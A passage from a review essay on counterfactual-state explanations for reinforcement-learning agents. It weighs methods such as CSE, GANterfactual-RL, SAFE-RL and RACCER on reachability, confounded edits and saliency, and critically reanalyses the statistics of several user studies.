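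Gajcin and Dusparic are right when the explanation is meant as advice. Their survey gives the example of a player of StarCraft, a strategy game about building armies, who wants to know why the agent didn't attack. A useful answer is that the player would first have to build an army, which the game allows. The agent might also attack if the enemy's base were undefended, but knowing that gives the player nothing to do. Advice also has to work reliably, and RACCER's stochastic certainty measures this.

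Policy fidelity matters less here, because a person who follows the advice doesn't have to play like the agent. On the dragon board, a player could chop the wall even though the agent wouldn't. It matters more to someone who wants to predict what the agent will do if left alone, as in the example of the red and blue keys.

People look at a Space Invaders agent's counterfactual states to learn how it works, not to take over mid-game and make it shoot. Very few of the agents in this literature have users who need advice on how to get a different action.

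For that purpose, excluding unreachable states would rule out some of the best experiments. One is STACHE's test of the trained taxi agent, which showed that the agent also picks up its passenger in most of the states with other destinations. A taxi can't change where its passenger wants to go, so the game can't get from the query state to those states, and RACCER could never have produced this result.

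Moving the goal is another such experiment. It's useless as advice, but a developer can use it to check what the agent has learned. If the agent keeps heading for where the goal used to be, it has learned to go to a location rather than to the goal.

Reachable states also make it harder to tell which change mattered, because other things can change with every action, whereas an edited state can differ from the original in just one way. By the time the agent on the dragon board stands above the dragon, its row and column have both changed, and a tree may have grown somewhere else.

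Reachability still matters for diagnosis because it affects how serious a flaw is. In the empty MiniGrid room, Elashkin and Grumberg found cases in which the agent would turn towards a wall if it were facing another way. They point out that standard evaluation had hidden this flaw, which makes sense because an agent's score reflects only the states its own play leads to. Turning is an ordinary action in MiniGrid, so the game can reach the altered state in a step or two, and a random action or a different starting direction could expose the flaw.

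A developer can usually put off fixing a mistake that the agent makes only in states no game can produce. One exception is an agent that gets its input from sensors, because a faulty sensor can report a state the world isn't in, and the agent will act on that report.

Unreachable states can be useful to ordinary users as well. In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic imagine a passenger who wonders why a driverless car is taking a longer route. The car explains that it would have taken the shorter road if that road had not been blocked. The passenger can't unblock the road, but the explanation still answers the question.

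### What an agent does in an unfamiliar state

A more fundamental objection to diagnosing a network with impossible states is that training shapes the network's output only for inputs like those it trained on. The network still returns an action for a very different frame, but that action may have little to do with how it decides during normal play. For example, we learn little about how an agent steers one submarine from the action it picks when shown two.

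Olson and colleagues do not score frames by the probability of the target action, because obviously unrealistic pictures can score well. Their reason gives this objection some support. The agent may therefore choose the target action because a frame is unrealistic, and not because the enemy has disappeared from it.

The objection is strong against frames with visible defects but weaker against states that the game can't reach from the query state, because many of those are familiar to the agent. For example, another game of Taxi may start with the same taxi position and passenger but a different destination, and the agent will have met this situation during training. States that fail the test of policy fidelity because the trained agent avoids them may be familiar too. Agents try many poor actions while they learn, and Olson and colleagues trained their normal agents on 50 million frames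 each.

The agent's action in a state that really is new to it is still a fact about the network. Someone who wants to know what the agent would do after a sensor fault needs this fact, but they should not use it to explain a decision the agent made in normal play.

Researchers could also measure how much the unfamiliarity of generated frames affects the agent. With an autoencoder method, they could have the generator redraw the query state without changing the action probabilities, then show the result to the agent. If the agent no longer chooses its original action, the redrawing alone affects its choice, and a counterfactual frame from the same generator is weak evidence of what the agent responds to. They could also look for recorded frames in which the same change happened naturally. For the Space Invaders example, these would be frames with a similar enemy formation but without that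 one enemy. If the agent usually chooses the target action there as well, the generated frame is more convincing.

### How to check an Atari frame

In the dragon game, a program can find exactly which boards are reachable by searching through them and keeping track of those it has already visited. There are at most 25 × 3⁵ = 6,075 boards, because the dragon doesn't move, the agent can be in at most 25 cells, and each of the five cells in the middle column is empty, a tree or a wall.

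A generated Atari frame is much harder to check. It's a picture, while the emulator's state is the content of the game's memory, and the picture may contain blur that no real frame has. One could still proceed as follows:

1. Save the emulator's state when the query state occurs, so that one can return to it.
2. Convert the generated frame into a list of objects with their positions. Comparing pixels wouldn't be enough, because a missing bullet hardly affects the total difference.
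3. Check the list against changes that only go one way. In Space Invaders, until the next wave begins, destroyed enemies don't return, damaged barriers don't recover and the formation never moves back up. A frame that breaks one of these rules is unreachable within the wave, and no search is necessary.
4. For the remaining frames, play different action sequences from the saved state and compare the objects on the screen with the list.

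The last step can't try every sequence of actions, because six actions give about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of 20 choices. The program would have to merge identical states and concentrate on sequences that bring the screen closer to the target. Finding the frame would prove that it is reachable, but if the search fails, the frame might still be reachable.

One would also have to decide how exact the match should be. Olson and colleagues' opening example removes one enemy and leaves the rest of the screen unchanged. To reach that state from the query state, the agent would have to shoot the enemy, and the whole formation would have moved by the time the shot arrived. The same problem affects one of their Q\*bert frames, which shows a neighbouring square already coloured. The character would have to hop there and back to colour it, and the enemies would move in the meantime. In games like these,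 a strict test would reject nearly every generated frame, including the most informative ones.

It would often be fairer to start from an earlier point, as RACCER-Rewind does, and ask whether the game could now look like the generated frame if the agent had shot that enemy a few seconds earlier. Policy fidelity would be easier to test, by letting the agent play many times from earlier saved states, with some randomness, and counting how often a similar screen comes up.

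Neither Olson and colleagues nor Huber and colleagues report this kind of check for their Atari frames, and the scores Samadi and colleagues published for SAFE-RL don't include one. The closest is Gajcin and Dusparic's search for generated boards in their two gridworlds.

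## Does the change show what the agent responded to?

Suppose a generated frame obeys the rules, the game can reach it, and the agent chooses the target action in it. If only one thing differs from the query state, such as a missing enemy, a viewer can conclude that this difference changed the agent's action. Most generated frames differ in several places, so the viewer has to work out which changes mattered.

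Olson and colleagues taught their study participants a simple rule, that any change to the picture influenced the agent's decision. In their tutorial, a self-driving car that was going to turn right goes straight on in the altered picture. A tree has fallen across the turning, and the car is already past the intersection. The facilitator explained that both changes influenced the decision. In the tutorial's Space Invaders example, the agent's action changes from "shoot" to "move right". In the altered frame, the ship is under a barrier, and the barrier is no longer damaged. Under the rule, the agent pays attention to both the ship and the barrier.

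The agent's choice supports a weaker conclusion. If it moves right in that frame, the two changes together are enough to make it do so, given the rest of the screen. We can't tell from the frame whether the ship's new position or the repaired barrier would have been enough alone, or whether the agent needed both. If the agent doesn't choose the target action, as usually happened when Huber and colleagues tested CSE, even the two changes together are not enough.

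### One query state, several counterfactual states

On the dragon board, removing the wall and moving the agent were both answers to "why not SHOOT?" With a generator, the answer also depends on settings such as CSE's weight $\lambda$. Olson and colleagues report that a fairly wide range of values gives frames of reasonable quality, so someone choosing by eye would have several candidate frames for the same query state and target action.

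Different methods also give different answers. In Samadi and colleagues' Pong examples, SAFE-RL drew a new ball near the agent's paddle. CSE drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. Viewers would conclude from the SAFE-RL frame that the agent follows the ball, but might suspect from the CSE frame that it responds to the score.

Two valid counterfactual states for the same query don't contradict each other, because an agent can have more than one reason to choose the target action. Showing people several states would keep them from mistaking one for the whole explanation. But Olson and colleagues didn't let participants explore freely, because many target actions left the image unchanged. They acknowledge that their selection limited diversity and may have kept people from forming a well-rounded idea of the agent.

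### Changes that accompany an action without causing it

The generator may change things in a frame that did not affect the agent's decision. It can blur a background or lose a bullet by accident, but training on frames sorted by action causes a more systematic error. The generator learns how "move right" frames differ from the others, including anything that tends to be on the screen when the agent moves right, even if the agent ignores it.

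Suppose a hypothetical agent plays Space Invaders by moving right if a bullet is falling towards its ship and shooting otherwise. It ignores the barriers, but bullets mostly get through to the ship where the barrier above it is already broken. Suppose the barrier overhead is broken in 90% of the recorded "move right" frames and 20% of the "shoot" frames, and that the dataset contains equal numbers of both.

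GANterfactual-RL's classifier, $D_{cls}$, has to predict the action from the frame. A barrier covers many more pixels than a bullet, so the classifier may learn to use the barrier first. If it used nothing else, it would give "move right" a probability of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.82 \text{ (barrier broken)}, \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.11 \text{ (barrier whole)}$$

The generator would cut its classification loss from 2.2 to 0.2 by breaking the barrier. If it also draws a falling bullet, the agent moves right and the frame counts as valid. A viewer who sees the bullet and the broken barrier wrongly concludes that the agent keeps track of its cover.

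CSE can make the same mistake. Its encoder removes whatever correlates with the action, here the barrier's condition, and its generator then fills that in from the action probabilities. SAFE-RL is less likely to make this mistake, because it computes the classification loss with the agent itself, and breaking the barrier doesn't make this agent more likely to move right. But its discriminator still favours combinations that are common in real frames, such as a broken barrier above a threatened ship.

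### Undoing one change at a time

The error would show up if someone put each changed object back as it was in the query state, left the other changes in place, and ran the agent again. Suppose the generator also moved an enemy. The hypothetical agent would respond as follows:

| Frame given to the agent | Action |
|---|---|
| Query state | SHOOT |
| All three changes: bullet added, barrier broken, enemy moved | MOVE RIGHT |
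| Bullet removed again | SHOOT |
| Barrier repaired again | MOVE RIGHT |
| Enemy moved back | MOVE RIGHT |

Only removing the bullet brings back the original action, so the bullet was necessary for the change and the other two edits were not.

Undoing changes is not enough by itself. If the generator had drawn two falling bullets, removing either would leave the other, the agent would keep moving right, and both would seem irrelevant. The tester should therefore also start from the query state and make each change alone. For two changes, A and B, the results distinguish three cases:

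| How the action depends on A and B | A undone | B undone | Only A made | Only B made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A matters, B doesn't | original | target | target | original |
| The agent needs both | original | original | original | original |
| Either is enough | target | target | target | target |

With more changes, undoing each one and making each one alone can still fail to show which matter. If any two of three changes are enough to produce the target action, undoing one leaves that action in place and making one alone never produces it, so all three look irrelevant. Trying every combination would show which ones produce the target action. This takes 8 frames for three changes and 1,024 for ten, with only one pass through the agent's network per frame.

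In an image, undoing a change means copying the region's original pixels back from the query state. If a ship has moved, the tester has to restore both its old and new positions, or the frame will contain two ships or none. SAFE-RL makes this easy, because setting its attention mask to 0 in a region restores the original pixels there.

A partly restored frame may be one the agent has never seen. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes verifying explanations by running the explained model, and includes a tool that edits a state and runs the policy on the result. It recommends marking an edit as inconclusive if the edit is invalid, produces an impossible state or changes several meaningful factors at once. Many generated Atari frames would be inconclusive for this last reason until someone had separated their changes. The papers on CSE, GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL report no test that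 undoes changes one at a time.

### An agent that cannot see its own ship

Researchers can also build an agent whose blind spot they know and check whether the generated frames agree with it. Olson and colleagues did this for their user study, which needed a flaw that people wouldn't notice by watching the agent play. They tried hiding several parts of the Space Invaders screen:

- With half the screen hidden, the agent played only in the visible half.
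- Without the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers.
- Without the enemies, they couldn't train an agent that played well.
- Without the barriers, nothing changed, because the agent eventually learned where they are.

The researchers settled on masking the strip of screen that contains the ship. The flawed agent needed 160 million game steps of training, compared with 50 million frames for the normal agent, and then scored almost the same as the normal agent.

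In all of CSE's frames for this agent, the ship stayed where it was. Huber and colleagues later tested CSE and GANterfactual-RL on the same agent, with target actions completely opposite to the original ones, and neither method moved the ship in the examples they show. Both methods sometimes changed the ship for the normal agent, which matters because a generator that changed almost nothing would also leave the flawed agent's ship alone.

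The result is evidence against the worst version of the correlation problem. The ship's position depends on the agent's earlier moves, so it could well correlate with its next move, and a generator could have learned to move the ship even though the agent can't see it.

The evidence comes from one flawed agent in one game, which both papers used. Olson and colleagues showed participants ten frames for it, all from a single episode. If CSE wrongly moved the ship in a quarter of its frames, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no move in ten independent frames. Huber and colleagues add a few published examples and give no count.

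The test also covers only one object. It shows that the methods didn't falsely implicate the ship, but not whether the enemies, bullets and barriers that did change had affected the agent. CSE's changes to those objects may be unreliable evidence, because its frames for the flawed agent produced the target action only about as often as chance. CSE was right about the ship even though most of these frames failed as counterfactual states. Huber and colleagues suggest that CSE leaves irrelevant objects alone because it is trained to separate the action from the rest of the scene, and that this is enough to reveal what an agent can't see. They argue that understanding a strategy also requires learning how the objects must change.

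An object that stays the same in the counterfactual may still affect how the agent plays. The agent that couldn't see the barriers still knew where they were, so its counterfactual frames could leave them unchanged even though its play depended on their positions.

### Pacman agents trained on different rewards

Huber and colleagues wanted agents that differ in strategy rather than eyesight, so they left the input complete and trained their three Pacman agents on different rewards. The agent rewarded for staying alive got 1 point for every step it survived and trained for 10 million steps, twice as long as the other two. Over 50 games, the agents behaved as follows:

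| Agent | Average game score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Staying alive | 944 | 6,490 |

The rewards clearly produced different behaviour, at least for the agent that learned to stay alive. Huber and colleagues then treated one object per agent as the correct answer to what mattered most for its strategy. For the agent that stays alive, that object was ordinary ghosts.

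We learn less about what an agent responds to from its reward than from a mask. The network can't respond to a masked ship, but a reward determines only what earns points. The power-pill agent also has a reason to avoid ghosts, since it can't collect more pills once it is dead. Huber and colleagues note that a reward specifies an agent's goals only indirectly, and that the resulting strategy may surprise people.

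The paper also doesn't report how often the frames for each agent changed ghosts, blue ghosts or power pills. That count would have tested the method directly. Instead, the study used the three agents to test whether people who saw the frames could name the right object, so the result depends on the viewers as well as the frames.

### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019, presented at ICLR 2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested another kind of explanation, saliency maps, by intervening in the game. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In 40 of these, the original researchers had not only said where the agent was focusing but also proposed a reason for its behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence.

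Atrey and colleagues then examined three hypotheses of their own on agents trained with the A2C algorithm. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set each object's position. They changed the game's variables and let the game draw the new frame, so every altered frame was one the game could render. They computed saliency maps for each frame with three methods, based on derivatives, blurring and masking whole objects.

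In Breakout, the map highlighted the gap in the brick wall, which fits the popular idea that agents aim at such tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the pattern, so the map had not been marking tunnels in general.

In Amidar, a game like Ms. Pacman, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's reward changed each time, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, and significant in only one case. Changing the score affected the agent, but the score's saliency was almost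 no guide to how much.

The last hypothesis was that enemies near the player are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, saliency had a weak but statistically significant correlation with distance for two of the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the relationship was not significant for any of the five.

These three hypotheses concern two games, and in Breakout and the enemy test the researchers measured the maps rather than the agent's actions. An agent that aimed at tunnels on only one side of the screen could give the same Breakout result. The map would then be right about that frame even though the general claim was wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't establish them alone.

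They also borrow the term "fat-hand" from research on causation, for an intervention that unintentionally alters relevant things besides its target. Using the hypothetical frame with the bullet and the broken barrier to test whether the agent responds to bullets would be a fat-hand intervention. The Amidar result also shows why looking at a frame can't settle which changes are irrelevant. Samadi and colleagues call CSE's edit to the Pong score unrelated to the decision, and it probably was, but an edit to the score would have mattered for the Amidar agent.

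### What this means for SAFE-RL

SAFE-RL's training penalises changes outside the regions that its saliency map marks. If the map misses an object the agent depends on, the penalty pushes the generator to leave that object unchanged and change the action through a different edit. The resulting frame may be valid and sparse but still show the wrong reason for the agent's action.

The changes can't serve as independent evidence for the map, either, because the loss favoured changes in the places the map marks. A viewer who sees that all the changes fall on the marked cars may mistake this for confirmation.

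Atrey and colleagues did not test Eigen-CAM, the method behind SAFE-RL's maps, or any driving environment, so their results are a reason for doubt rather than a refutation. SAFE-RL's results show that edits concentrated in the marked regions were enough to change the motorway agent's action in every test state, but not that its original decision depended on those regions. One could test how much the map contributes by training SAFE-RL with maps taken from unrelated frames. If validity stayed as high, the generator could change the action wherever it was allowed to draw, and one could learn little about the agent from the location of the edits.

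### Pong agents that follow the wrong paddle

Later work has found a real case of the correlation problem. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes Pong agents that use the height of the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. This works because the opponent follows the ball, and agents that do it can reach the maximum score. Saliency maps don't expose the habit. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), they highlight the ball and both paddles, which leads viewers to think the agent attends to everything relevant.

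A counterfactual generator could mislead people in the same way. In recorded frames the ball and the opponent's paddle rise and fall together, so a generator asked for a state in which the agent moves up would probably move both. The agent would move up, and most viewers would think it was responding to the ball. Putting the ball back while leaving the paddle in its new place would show whether the agent still moves up.

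Researchers now have better tools for such edits. The 2025 paper on human intelligence presents HackAtari, which makes controlled changes to the Atari games researchers commonly use, mostly simplifications that people would find no harder than the original. Since the games' source code is not public, HackAtari alters the emulated console's memory. *JAXtari* (2026) instead rewrites Atari-style games so that researchers can edit the objects and rules in the code. According to *JAXtari*, the HackAtari results show that agents can fail even when a variant is easier for people. With both tools, the game draws the edited scene, so a moved ball can keep its motion across all four frames. Pasting in pixels can't guarantee this. No one seems to have used either tool yet to check generated counterfactual frames.

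## Do people understand agents better after seeing them?

Four user studies have tested whether counterfactual states help people understand an agent. Participants got better at finding an object that an agent can't see and at naming the object that matters most to it, but not at choosing the right agent for a task.

### Which of two agents is flawed?

Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people at Oregon State University who were not machine learning experts. Thirty saw CSE's frames, and the other thirty saw real frames from the nearest-neighbour lookup. Everyone first played Space Invaders for five minutes and watched two videos, each showing a different agent clearing the screen of enemies. One of the agents could not see its own ship. Participants then said which agent had a malfunction, with "can't tell" as an option, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the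 barriers.

After a tutorial, participants went through 20 query states, ten from each agent in mixed order, and spent at least 30 seconds on each. For each one, they saw the query state, its counterfactual state and a picture highlighting the changes, and ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. The program then added up each participant's ticks for each agent in a table and a bar chart, and asked the two original questions again.

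| Group | When asked | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Right agent and right flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE | after the videos | 17 (57%) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| | after the frames | 27 (90%) | 2 | 1 | 18 (60%) |
| Nearest neighbour | after the videos | 19 (63%) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| | after the frames | 14 (47%) | 9 | 7 | 5 (17%) |

A person who guesses both answers is right 12.5% of the time, so about four people in a group of 30 would name the exact flaw by luck. Five people in the nearest-neighbour group named it, which is no evidence that its frames helped. The paper reports the rise from 0 to 17% as significant (p = 0.014), but the starting score of zero is unexpectedly low. If all 60 participants had guessed after watching the videos, seven or eight would have been right, yet none were. They had just watched both agents avoid every bullet, so they probably thought the ship was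 the object an agent was least likely to be blind to. Anything that made them doubt this and guess would have raised the score to about 12.5%.

The p-values for finding the flawed agent also need some care. For the rise from 57% to 90%, Olson and colleagues give p = 10⁻⁹ in one place and 0.0011 in another. They also write that the nearest-neighbour group became significantly more successful (p = 0.0009), although its success rate fell. Both of the larger p-values can be reproduced with a chi-squared test that treats the counts after the videos as the expected ones. For the nearest-neighbour group, the test statistic is

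$$\frac{(9-9)^2}{9} + \frac{(14-19)^2}{19} + \frac{(7-2)^2}{2} = 0 + 1.3 + 12.5 = 13.8$$

The significant result comes almost entirely from the "can't tell" answers, which rose from two to seven. It therefore reflects more confusion among participants, which matches their comments. One wrote of the real frames, "I was not sure how it related to the decision to move or shoot."

The same 30 people in the CSE group answered before and after, so the right test is based on how many changed their answer. The paper doesn't report this number, but its totals imply that between 10 and 13 people switched to the right agent and at most 3 switched away from it. An exact McNemar's test on these switches gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.02. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than a p-value of 10⁻⁹ would imply.

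No group answered the questions twice without seeing any frames, so some of the gain could come from having more time to think. The bar chart may also have helped, and one participant in the CSE group wrote that it influenced the decision most. But the nearest-neighbour group had the same time and chart and did worse, so neither can account for the whole difference between the groups.

All 60 participants said the explanation was useful, including the 30 whose answers got worse on average. This is a good reason not to rely on people's reports of whether an explanation helped them.

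The task was also easier than real acceptance testing. Participants knew that exactly one agent was flawed and that the flaw was one of four kinds of blindness, which a tester with a new agent would not know.

### Who chose the states and the target actions?

In all of these studies, the researchers chose which situations people saw and which "why not?" question each counterfactual state answered. Participants could not ask their own questions, even though a counterfactual state is supposed to answer a question that somebody has.

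Olson and colleagues chose query states by the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, apparently preferring states where the agent strongly favoured one action. They kept the states at least ten steps apart because the flawed agent favoured one action most strongly at the start of the episode, and its examples would otherwise have come from there.

Olson and colleagues then chose the two groups' target actions by opposite rules. They used the most distant alternative for CSE, because the closest one often left the picture unchanged, and the closest for the nearest-neighbour method, because more distant states looked dramatically different from the query state. This was fair to both methods, since each rule was chosen to show its method at its best. But it means that the study compared two combinations of a method and a selection rule, and that people in the two groups often saw counterfactuals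 for different target actions in the same state.

They also raised CSE's weight $\lambda$ to 100 for the flawed agent, to make the changes visible. If the aliens and barriers change more and the ship still doesn't move, the blind spot is easier to see. A tester could raise $\lambda$ too, but would have to choose a value for each agent without knowing which one is flawed. The paper doesn't report how well people did with the usual $\lambda$.

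For their study of Pacman agents, Huber and colleagues used the HIGHLIGHTS-Div algorithm, which picks the states that matter most to the agent's play while keeping them varied. The target action was to turn around in a corridor or to take a randomly chosen new direction at an intersection. They avoided actions that would run into a wall, because the game ignores them.

Gajcin and Dusparic used a modified version of the algorithm on the dragon board because the original mostly picked states in which the agent should SHOOT. They always showed counterfactuals for the same two actions, CHOP and SHOOT.

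We don't know which counterfactual states people would have picked themselves. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) provides some evidence from automated decisions about people. In a pilot with 20 online workers, people preferred the closest explanation in only 63.81% of cases. After a second study, in which 41 people dealt with credit applications over two days, the researchers built a model of how users choose that predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. If people who watch agents have similar preferences, the closest state would often not be the one they want.

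### What matters to a Pacman agent?

Huber and colleagues asked people to identify what an agent's strategy depends on, which is harder than finding a blind spot. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and registered their hypotheses in advance. A control group saw only query states and the agent's actions. The other two groups also saw a counterfactual state for each query state, generated by CSE for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other.

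Each participant saw five states for each of the three Pacman agents. For each agent, they then selected up to two objects that they thought were most important to its strategy, from a list of Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point if they chose the object that the agent's reward emphasised and no other object except Pacman. The highest possible score was 3, and someone who picked one object at random for each agent would average 0.5.

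| Group | Participants kept (of 30) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual states | 30 | 0.80 |
| CSE | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Huber and colleagues compared the groups using one-tailed Mann-Whitney U tests, which rank the scores of two groups together and check whether the group expected to do better ranks higher. The GANterfactual-RL group scored higher than the control group (U = 181, p = 0.001) and the CSE group (U = 232, p = 0.038). Based on the U values, a randomly chosen person from the GANterfactual-RL group would score higher than one from the control group about 74% of the time, and higher than one from the CSE group about 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

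The advantage over the control group is well supported by the usual statistical standards, but the advantage over CSE is not. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value for the CSE comparison to 0.08, and the researchers made three comparisons without correcting for the number of tests.

The evidence for CSE's advantage over the control group is weaker still. Huber and colleagues had predicted that CSE's frames would mislead people, so they tested whether the control group did better, and got p = 0.953. A value this close to 1 means that the CSE group did better. They conclude that even CSE's frames improved understanding, but their test was not designed to show this. A test in the opposite direction would give a p-value of about 0.05, but it is not legitimate to switch direction after seeing the results. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09.

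The exclusions are another weakness. The researchers removed people who gave nonsensical answers, finished far too quickly or never looked at a counterfactual state. The last rule could only apply to the two groups that had counterfactual states, so an equally careless person in the control group might have stayed in. They removed nobody from the control group, two people from the CSE group and seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, which left that group with fewer than the 28 people their calculation called for. The exclusions probably raised GANterfactual-RL's average, but they can't explain the whole gain. Even if all seven had scored 0, the group's average would have been about 1.27, still well above 0.80. If the two people removed from the CSE group had also scored 0, GANterfactual-RL's lead over CSE would have shrunk to less than 0.2 points.

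Scoring higher in this task did not help people choose between agents. For each pair, participants said which agent they would rather have play for them to get more points, and which to survive longer. This was meant to show whether people's trust in the agents was appropriate. No group did significantly better than another (p-values ranged from 0.536 to 0.876). Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well enough to judge a strategy. For example, many assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points, but the agent trained to stay alive scored the fewest points.

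The explanations also didn't make people more satisfied. On a five-point scale, the control group rated its satisfaction at 3.77 after the first task, compared with 3.20 for the CSE group (p = 0.004). Huber and colleagues tested whether the GANterfactual-RL group was more satisfied than the control group and report that it was not (p = 0.996 and 0.967 for the two tasks). P-values this close to 1 suggest that it was less satisfied, but a one-tailed test for higher satisfaction can't establish that. The researchers suspect that the extra mental effort and the visual artifacts were responsible.

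### How could CSE help if its frames rarely changed the action?

When Huber and colleagues fed CSE's frames back into the two Space Invaders agents, the agents chose the target action for fewer than one in five of them. Yet 90% of the people who saw such frames identified the flawed agent.

Huber and colleagues' explanation, that CSE's training leaves irrelevant objects unchanged, fits how its code $E(s)$ works. The flawed agent can't see its ship, so the ship's position does little to predict its action and can stay in the code. The generator then redraws the ship in the same place. For the normal agent, the position helps predict the action, so training tends to remove it from the code, and the ship can move. The frames therefore correctly reflect the difference between the two agents, even if neither agent would take the target action in them.

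The nearest-neighbour group's results support this account. Its frames came from real play, in which the agent usually took the target action, so most should have been valid. But they often showed the flawed agent's ship in a new position, and only five people found the flaw. For this task, keeping the irrelevant object still mattered more than changing the action.

The tutorial's rule, that every change influenced the decision, also happened to lead people to the right answer. Anyone who followed it and counted how often the ship was highlighted would have found the flaw without thinking about actions. Many seem to have done roughly this, since the CSE group most often answered "mostly highlights" (204 of 600 answers) when asked which part of the explanation they had used. The same rule could have led them to false beliefs about the aliens or barriers, but the test didn't check for those.

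The frames in the 2021 study may also have been better than the later measurement suggests, since Samadi and colleagues found a far higher validity for CSE in Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues may have trained a weaker version of CSE, if it learned only from the 400,000 or so states they collected per agent and not from 25 million. Running the two agents on the 20 frames that the participants saw would settle part of the question, but neither paper reports doing this.

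The explanation about the ship applies only partly to Pacman, because none of the three Pacman agents had a blind spot. CSE's gain there was smaller and may be due to chance. GANterfactual-RL did better, and its frames changed the agent's action about twice as often as CSE's. This fits the idea that validity matters more when people have to understand a strategy. But GANterfactual-RL also changed much less of each picture, and the study can't separate the effect of smaller changes from the effect of validity.

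In both games, it would help to add a placebo group that sees frames made for randomly assigned target actions, with misleading labels. If this group did as well as the others, the frames would be helping people by drawing their attention to the objects on the screen, regardless of the labels.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER's explanations against GANterfactual-RL's on the dragon board. They recruited 153 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and kept the 121 who passed the attention checks. Of these, 58 saw counterfactual states from GANterfactual-RL and 63 saw ones from RACCER.

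Participants learned about two agents, one after the other. Agent A walks round walls to save points, and agent B chops through them to finish quickly. For each agent, participants saw ten states with the agent's action and two counterfactual states. Then they predicted the agent's action in ten new states without help.

The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94% (one-tailed Mann-Whitney U test, p = 0.0185). The difference is statistically significant but small, at about one more correct answer per person out of 20 predictions.

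The study had no group without counterfactual states, so we can't tell whether either kind helped. Someone who knows the rules can predict many of a trained agent's actions without seeing counterfactual states, such as shooting when it has a clear line to the dragon. Participants could also have learned from the actions shown in the ten example states.

Participants next said which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group was right in 53.17% of its answers and the GANterfactual-RL group in 58.62% (p = 0.6509). Guessing between two agents gives 50%, and neither result is clearly better. These scores are surprisingly low, because the agents differ most visibly in what they do at a wall. Most participants evidently predicted many actions correctly but did not remember which agent avoided the walls, or did not connect that habit to cost and speed.

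Participants also rated the explanations on seven qualities from 1 to 5. RACCER's scored significantly higher for being useful (p = 0.0057), complete (p = 0.0095) and detailed (p = 0.0190). There was no significant difference in how trustworthy, reliable or actionable they seemed, and Gajcin and Dusparic give no p-value for how satisfying they were. If we correct for seven tests by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven, only the result for usefulness remains significant. The rating for "actionable" is disappointing for a method whose purpose is to find states that a person can reach. The display may explain this, because the published example shows two boards and doesn't seem to include the actions that lead to them.

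Gajcin and Dusparic write that they filtered out unrealistic counterfactual states. This presumably removed GANterfactual-RL's impossible boards and may have made the comparison closer than it would be in practice. They mention no filter for validity, so some participants in the GANterfactual-RL group may have seen boards labelled SHOOT in which the agent would not have shot.

### Newer studies

Only one study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether generated counterfactual states help people understand an agent. Singh and colleagues showed 70 people videos of their coffee-making agents failing, or working inefficiently, in a changed kitchen. Everyone saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture from the reverse world model, and the other 33 were the control group. All participants identified the cause of the failure by choosing one of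 four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

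The difference is significant in every row (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.006). People with the pictures were also more satisfied (p ≈ 0.0036), trusted the system more (p ≈ 0.034), reported less mental effort and took no longer. Huber and colleagues found the opposite for satisfaction. The task may be the reason, because the pictures showed almost directly what people had to find.

Because each agent had learned only one layout, participants could find the cause by comparing the snapshot with the generated picture. The researchers had also picked out the moment when the agent went wrong and shown it to participants as one of the four snapshots. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that are working normally.

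Other recent studies test different kinds of explanation. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Amitai and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of what would have happened on a motorway if the agent had chosen another action. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a test in which people choose an agent's next plan from eight options in a strategy game about building bases. One group sees small causal models, while the control group can look back at earlier states. Studies of counterfactual states would benefit from a control group that also gets useful information, because it is a harder comparison than one that gets nothing.

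In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues published EARL without a user study. They name this as a limitation and call for studies of whether counterfactual states support real-world decisions.
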